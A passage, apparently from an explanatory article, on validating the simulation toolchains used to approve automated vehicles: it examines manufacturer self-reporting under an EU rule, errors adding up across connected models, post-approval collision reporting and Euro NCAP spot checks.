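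They make the charge mainly against the frameworks that companies use among themselves, and call the EU rule a useful baseline that remains general and qualitative. The text of the rule suggests that the charge applies to it too. The manufacturer proposes the tolerance, selects the validation scenarios, runs the comparison and writes the handbook. The authority must read the handbook, but physical tests of the toolchain are optional. The clause on staff competence is also unclear. It says that the authority may not substitute its judgement "with that of the manufacturer", which could mean either that the authority may not defer to the manufacturer or that it may not overrule it.

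Barbedienne and colleagues also argue that all five frameworks assess single models, whereas engineers connect many models into one simulation. Suppose the simulated sensor makes the car brake 0.4 metres too early, the simulated brakes shorten the stop by 0.5 metres and the simulated tyres shorten it by another 0.4. Each model meets a tolerance of half a metre, but together they make the car stop 1.3 metres too early. If the errors were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.75 metres. Nobody can tell from three separate certificates whether the errors add up or partly cancel. Errors can also arise between the parts of a simulation, as when Wagner and colleagues smoothed their recorded positions and lost the sensors' delay.

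They survey methods for measuring how much each model affects the final result but find none that fully solves the problem. Standard sensitivity analysis varies individual settings, like the braking strength in the example above, and doesn't measure how much a whole model contributes. Comparing the complete simulation with reality would be more direct, but carmakers and suppliers often lack the data early in development or can't share them.

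The EU rule answers this second objection better than the critics acknowledge. It calls for manufacturers to carry all the uncertainties through the toolchain to the final result, and it lists testing the integrated system as one way to validate the toolchain. However, it doesn't specify how to calculate the resulting uncertainty, and manufacturers may choose to validate the parts instead.

The argument for allowing self-reporting is that the handbook is only one of several checks. To gain EU approval, a vehicle must also drive in front of the authority, whatever its simulation predicts. After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicle's record on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. This reporting should reveal an overoptimistic simulation, although possibly only after someone has been hurt. Written tolerances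 and stored versions also give an investigator something more definite to check than a general assurance that the simulator is realistic.

Euro NCAP's spot checks come closest to meeting both objections, because an outsider picks the tests and compares the output of the whole simulation with a real car's behaviour. They cover a narrow range of manoeuvres and leave out simulated perception, but an approval authority could use the same procedure for a driverless vehicle. The EU rule already permits this, and making it compulsory would be a modest change.

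Authorities would need people who can do this work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations left several issues unresolved, including the qualifications of authorities and their test organisations, credibility levels and safety margins. Participants proposed another workshop for January.
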